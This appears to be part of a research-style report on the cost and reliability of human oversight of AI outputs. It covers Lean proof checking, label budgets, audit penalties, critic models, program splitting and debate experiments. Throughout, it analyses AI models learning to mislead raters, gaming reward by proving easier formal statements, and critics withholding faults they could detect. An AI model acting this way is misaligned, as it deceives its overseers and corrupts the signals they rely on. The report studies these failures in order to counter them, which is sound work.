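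On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. If an expert needed 20 hours per manuscript, checking them all would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. If every manuscript had a Lean proof that cut this to two hours, the total would be 1,444 hours. Both times are assumptions, and only the manuscripts that have a Lean proof would be faster to check.

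Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose AI use, but referees will probably face more AI-assisted proofs, and most mathematical papers have no formal version that a computer could check.

People spend the remaining hours on what the kernel can't check, above all whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right may therefore be easier to prove than the real theorem, or may say something different in the cases that matter. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion,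 because no case satisfies the assumptions.

The definitions need the same attention. A theorem may take one line to state while the definitions it relies on take hundreds, and an error in any of those lines can change what the theorem means. The reader should also check whether the author added axioms, since an added axiom can stand in for a missing proof, as "sorry" does. This check is quick because Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

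Referees also judge more than correctness. Scientific American reported that one of Astra's results was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Lean would accept the proof whether or not the idea was new. A rater deciding how important a result is, or whether it deserves publication, must still know the literature.

For formal proofs, *a* in the formula above is therefore near zero, as long as the statements and definitions stay about the same size. But someone must first produce the formal version. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the ten August proofs, and that work should count as part of the checking effort even if models take over more of it.

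Few of the tasks that raters judge can be stated in a form that Lean could check. People can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but the specification has to capture what the user wanted, and most software requests are much vaguer than a theorem. Nobody can state formally that a report is sound or that an experiment was worth running. For such work, a developer can automatically check only some parts, such as a calculation or a data transformation.

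If training rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, letting the model write the formal statement as well carries the same risk as letting it write its own tests. It can learn to choose statements that are easier to prove than what the user asked for. A developer can reduce this risk by having an expert write or approve the statement before the model starts the proof.

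## Can a small number of careful judgments do the work of many?

A computer can check a formal proof with almost no human time, but most outputs still need a person's judgment, and careful judgment is expensive. A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert judgments could use them as training labels or to audit outputs that ordinary raters have approved. Alternatively, AI tools could help ordinary raters find more errors themselves.

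### Dividing a budget between good and cheap labels

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between many cheap labels and a few good ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard tests on subjects such as science and social situations. The good labels were the tests' own answers, and each cost one imaginary unit. The cheap labels came from a small model with 0.5 billion parameters and cost a tenth as much. The researchers trained Llama 3, a larger model with 8 billion parameters, on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%.

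| Budget (price of one good label = 1) | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all |
| 65 | 70% | all |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | none |

With a small budget, the model learned more from ten cheap, mediocre labels than from one good label. With a budget of 257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. By then the model had learned most of what it could from cheap labels, so good labels became the better purchase. With the largest budget, it was best to buy only good labels.

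These proportions would save a lot of money if they held for long tasks. At $400 per label, the figure assumed earlier for 16-hour tasks, 1,025 good labels would cost $410,000, about a tenth of what 10,000 would cost.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 256 good labels were enough to bring out most of the ability of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, though differences in its earlier training or in OpenAI's training service may partly explain this.

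A few labels can be enough because the model already contains most of the needed knowledge and only has to learn what the developer is asking for. They can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Mallen and Belrose also tested only yes-or-no classification, so their results apply more directly to training a reward model than to training a model that writes programs or reports. Their tests could not reliably measure accuracy above 99%. Good labels might matter more in that range, because they help settle unusual cases, or they might matter less.

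The choice of cases for experts to label can also matter. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on cheap labels, then used the good labels for the cases where it was least certain. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, and at larger budgets it made no difference. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies a similar idea to labeling a whole dataset. Its method collects expert labels where an AI model is least certain and is designed to keep the share of wrong labels below a limit chosen in advance. However, a model may be confident about a misleading answer, so experts also need to judge a random sample of the cases where it is confident.

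Experts who don't know the right answer can still contribute. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use labels that only rule out one option, such as a chemist's verdict that answer C is impossible. Suppose a question has K options and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one the expert rules out. If the model chooses the ruled-out option in a share m of cases, its accuracy is

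1 − (K − 1) · m.

With four options and m = 10%, the accuracy is 70%. On the same assumptions, about four labels of this kind give as precise an estimate as one ordinary label. Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label and use them to improve an AI system. But experts are probably least likely to rule out a wrong option that looks convincing. If the model tends to choose such options, m will be too low and the model will look more accurate than it is.

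### Why more raters can repeat the same mistake

The cheap labels in Mallen and Belrose's experiment came from a small model, and misled people make different mistakes. If raters get a yes-or-no label wrong at random with probability e, then n of their labels are worth roughly

n · (1 − 2e)²

correct ones for estimating an average. At an error rate of 25%, ten cheap labels are worth about 2.5 good ones, so they are a bargain at a tenth of the price.

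Combining many judgments fails when raters make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each rater approves a certain kind of well-argued wrong answer 65% of the time, about the rate among readers in the RLHF experiments described earlier. If three raters judge independently, their majority will approve it 72% of the time. Training the reward model on more labels will only make it more consistent in giving such answers a high score.

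Burns and colleagues, whose work Mallen and Belrose build on, found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than those labels. This is plausible when the mistakes in the labels follow no simple pattern, because the truth is then easier to learn than the mistakes. But "approve answers with relevant-looking quotations" is a simple pattern that a reward model could learn quickly. The results from small models therefore probably overstate the value of cheap labels from raters whom a model has learned to mislead.

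When many questions share one source, as in QuALITY, careful judgments cost only about twice as much as hurried ones, so a developer would have little reason to buy the hurried ones.

### How large a penalty an audit needs

In an expert audit, ordinary raters or a reward model score all the outputs, and an expert then examines a small sample carefully. If the expert finds a misleading output, the developer can replace its reward with a penalty. The penalty has to be large because the expert checks few outputs, just as the fine for riding a train without a ticket has to be many times the fare because inspectors check few passengers.

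Suppose that a misleading output earns a reward of 1 with probability F, that an expert audits it with probability q, and that the audit exposes it with probability d, in which case it earns −P instead. Its expected reward is

(1 − q·d) · F − q·d · P.

Misleading the rater stops paying when this falls below zero, which means when

q·d · P > (1 − q·d) · F.

If F = 0.65, experts audit one output in a hundred, and they expose 90% of the misleading outputs they examine, the penalty P must exceed about 72. The table gives the minimum penalty for other cases with F = 0.65.

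| Share of outputs audited | Experts expose 90% | Experts expose 50% | Experts expose 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 129 | 216 |
| 5% | 14 | 25 | 43 |
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 10 |

These figures hold if the model would otherwise earn nothing. If an honest admission of uncertainty earned 0.5 on average, a penalty of 16 would be enough in the first case, because misleading the rater would only have to earn less than honesty. Raters who reject every "I don't know" therefore make much larger penalties or much more frequent audits necessary.

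A penalty of 72 is hard to learn from because only one misleading output in 111 incurs it. If a training step includes 64 misleading outputs, there is a 56% chance that none is penalized, in which case the step rewards misleading the raters. Occasionally, one penalized output pushes the model very hard in the other direction. Over many steps the two effects balance, but the variance of the reward is about 200 times what it would be without audits, so the developer would need about 200 times as many outputs to estimate the average reward equally well.

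Developers could limit the size of any single reward to keep training stable, but this would remove the deterrent. With the penalty capped at 10, a misleading output would still earn 0.55 on average. Large penalties also increase the effect of experts' mistakes. If experts wrongly judge 20% of the correct outputs they audit to be misleading, those outputs lose an average of 0.14 each, and the model may learn to avoid difficult but correct answers.

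A smaller penalty is enough if experts audit the outputs most likely to be misleading. Suppose an automatic check flags 5% of all outputs, and these include half of the misleading ones. If experts audit a fifth of the flagged outputs, they still examine only 1% of all outputs but 10% of the misleading ones, and the required penalty falls from 72 to about 7. The model could learn to avoid the flags, so some audits should remain random.

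The developer can also use the experts' findings to retrain the reward model. One discovery then lowers the scores of many similar outputs, so no single output needs an extreme penalty. This works only if the reward model learns to detect what the exposed outputs have in common, which may take many examples.

It takes far fewer audits to measure errors than to deter them. If experts examine 100 randomly chosen approved outputs and find that 10 are wrong, the share of all approved outputs that are wrong is probably between about 4% and 16%, whether there are ten thousand approved outputs or a million. A developer could use this estimate to decide when to stop training or replace the reward model.

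### When the experts are misled too

An audit penalty works only on errors that experts can find. Rearranging the condition above shows that a misleading output still pays if the chance that an audit exposes it satisfies

d < F / (q · (P + F)).

With F = 0.65, q = 1% and a penalty of 200, misleading outputs that experts would expose less than 32% of the time still gain more than they lose on average. Training would discourage the errors that experts usually catch but favour those they usually miss, so audit results could improve even as the missed errors became more common. Experts would probably miss some misleading outputs this often, since even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion.

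Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation*, offer a simple model of checks in sequence. If a share e of the initial labels is wrong, the first person catches a share d₁ of the errors and a reviewer catches a share d₂ of the rest, then the final error rate is

e · (1 − d₁) · (1 − d₂).

If 20% of labels are wrong and two people check them in turn, each catching half of the errors they see, 5% remain wrong. But if the same convincing presentation misleads both people, the second may catch almost none of what the first missed, leaving close to 10% wrong. Kothari and colleagues, most of whom work for Centific, a company in the data-labelling business, use this model to argue for checking early. They acknowledge that they have not tested this claim.

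Auditors can reduce shared mistakes by working from the source and reaching their own answer before they read the model's argument. This makes an audit slower, because auditors lose some of the time they would save by only checking an answer.

A developer can measure how reliable its auditors are by planting errors for them to find. Kothari and colleagues describe an annotation platform with a "honeypot" mode, which mixes items with known answers into the normal queue. A developer could do the same with misleading outputs and count how many the auditors approve. This test would overstate the auditors' reliability if people planted cruder errors than the model makes.

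### What many attempts do to a good rater

Even a low false positive rate gives a model something to exploit, because training lets it make many attempts and reinforces whatever earns approval. If each wrong answer independently passes with probability f, then at least one of n passes with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
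| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, it takes 14 attempts before a wrong answer is more likely than not to have been accepted. At 1%, it takes 69 attempts. Raters who make a fifth as many mistakes delay the first wrong acceptance about fivefold but don't prevent it. The larger verifiers in Kirchner and colleagues' games likewise took longer to exploit.

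The damage this does depends on how often the model is right. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, only about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. If 1% of the attempts are correct, about 85% of the approved answers are wrong, and that share is still 52% if raters approve only 1% of wrong answers. So on the hardest problems, where few attempts are correct, even very good raters can mostly reward errors.

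The assumption of independence is unrealistic and can mislead in both directions. Attempts by the same model resemble one another, so a rater who rejects one will often reject the rest. Some questions may also have no wrong answer that convinces a careful rater. If wrong answers pass 10% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, the average pass rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one passes is 33% after 10 attempts and approaches 50% with more.

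But the model's attempts during training aren't random. Once a rater approves a wrong answer, training makes the model produce more like it, and these may pass far more often than 5% of the time. This depends on why the first one passed. If the rater never checks a certain kind of step, errors in those steps can keep passing. Similar answers have no such advantage if the rater was just briefly inattentive.

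In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a model write several arguments for an assigned answer to a QuALITY question, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, could not see the story the question was about. The judge became less accurate as the number of arguments to choose from increased, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

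### Critiques that point out errors

A developer can have a model look for errors and show them to the rater instead of paying for more expert time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with summaries that answered a question about a text. Some came from a model, some from people who tried to answer well, and some from people who deliberately hid a flaw. The raters had no time limit and had to list as many faults as they could. Half of the time, they also saw up to eight critiques written by a model.

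| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters took almost the same time with assistance, and they spent the little extra time writing down more faults. The share of valid criticisms also stayed about the same, but raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. The experiment is unusually relevant because it used deliberately misleading outputs. Even with both the text and the critiques, raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

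Programs are closer to what developers now need to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic based on GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. This is a cheap way to produce gold labels, because the person who inserts a bug knows where it is. A contractor could then judge whether a critique had found the bug without searching the whole program.

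The critic found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors, who came from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The time they spent and the ability to run code did not make up for the knowledge they lacked.

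Contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from the critic's comments. These joint reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's own. They reported fewer invented bugs than the critic's reviews, but more than reviews by people working alone. The researchers could make the critic write longer reviews, which reported more real bugs and more invented ones. They don't know which balance of the two would produce the best training data. We also can't tell from the 50-minute median whether the critic saved any time.

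OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that it had a fault that substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged. It still suggests that a critic could choose outputs for experts to audit. The critiques that scored best were also more likely to point to real problems.

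A critic can mislead raters just as the original model can. McAleese and colleagues note that a critic may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which training could then exploit. To guard against this, they have a person accept or reject each comment, and contractors rejected many. This helps less when a comment makes an obscure claim that the contractor can't check.

A critic may also fail to mention a fault it could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones with their ability to explain what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew. The absence of criticism is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct.

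### Splitting a program into parts

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model rewrote difficult programs as several short functions, each with its own description. The researchers wanted to make the programs easier to repair, so they scored each version by

∫₀ᵀ quality(t) dt,

where quality(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t. A version scores well if people can repair it thoroughly and quickly.

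Eleven expert programmers, including several programming olympiad medallists, and 19 less experienced ones repaired programs for 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

| Group | Programs fully repaired, original version | Programs fully repaired, split version |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With the split version, the less experienced group did about as well as experts working on the original. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Participants earned $30 an hour, so this reduces the cost per program from $20 to $6. Experts became 2.4 times as fast. Splitting helped little with problems that took less than 25 minutes to repair.

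Splitting a program could introduce new errors, so the researchers ran each split version and the original on the available tests and discarded versions whose outputs differed from the original's. Nearly all of GPT-4's versions passed this check, though they could still behave differently from the original on inputs that no test covered.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people approve wrong programs, because every program they saw was wrong. Wen and colleagues also list the lack of programs with subtle, misleading errors as a limitation. Splitting might help people check such programs too, because programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, and splitting a program reverses both changes. But an error that spans two functions may become harder to notice if each function looks right on its own.

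When people compared two versions of a split without repairing them, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of past repairs. A developer who chooses tools by asking raters which they prefer could therefore choose the wrong ones.

### Debate between two models

In a debate, two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A false claim should fail if the opponent can expose it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on hard questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judges could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short, verified quotations from it. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues later ran a similar experiment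 with newer models as debaters.

| Judge and debaters | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| A model judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

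The human debaters in the first row came mostly from New York University's debate team. When one of them was the only adviser and defended a wrong answer, judges accepted the answer 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the same, judges accepted the answer only 13% of the time, which explains why debate added so little in the second row. Debate is therefore most useful against an adviser who is good at misleading people.

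Debates also took less reading than consultations with a single adviser. Debates between people were 68% as long, and the judges saw only about 3.5% of the story. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, transcripts had at most 900 words, which take about four minutes to read, while a typical story would have taken over 20 minutes. The researchers collected 6,476 human judgments in more than a thousand hours, so if those hours cover all of them, a judgment took at least nine minutes on average. Debate would then take about half as much rater time as reading the story, with accuracy similar to the 89% that Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers scored on hard questions.

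Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The researchers suggest requiring at least two rounds. Judges who were at least 95% sure of their verdict were right only 88% of the time. In the later experiment, judges were more cautious. Discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A developer could send the other 35% of the questions to experts.

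These results seem to conflict with the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which arguments did not help raters. The main difference is probably that Parrish and colleagues' raters could search the story themselves, while the judges in the later experiments knew only what the debaters told them about it. Jain and colleagues' raters, who could search the web, also became no more accurate when they saw a case for each verdict. Debate may therefore help mainly when raters cannot read the source themselves.

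Debate depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect that other fields could use experimental data or quotations from trusted publications instead. A harder problem is that one debater in these experiments always had the right answer to defend. If a model proposes two wrong answers to an open question, the better-argued one will still win. Both debaters might also produce arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would then report that they are unsure, but that would require better-calibrated confidence than their judges had.

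### Newer experiments with assisted raters

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found smaller benefits. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The most direct form of assistance, showing people the model's suggestions, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and 61% of people still adopted the wrong suggestion. This kind of help is therefore weakest on the low-confidence items that a developer would most want people to decide.

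*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants who were given a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with this display and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. A developer could use such a display to collect more verdicts for the same money, but the raters' higher confidence would be a poor reason to trust those verdicts more.

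*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that judges are difficult to help once they have seen an answer from an AI they know is usually right. It proposes studying how the most successful judges work and training models to copy their methods. This would let a few good raters influence many more labels, but the models could also copy any blind spots those raters share.
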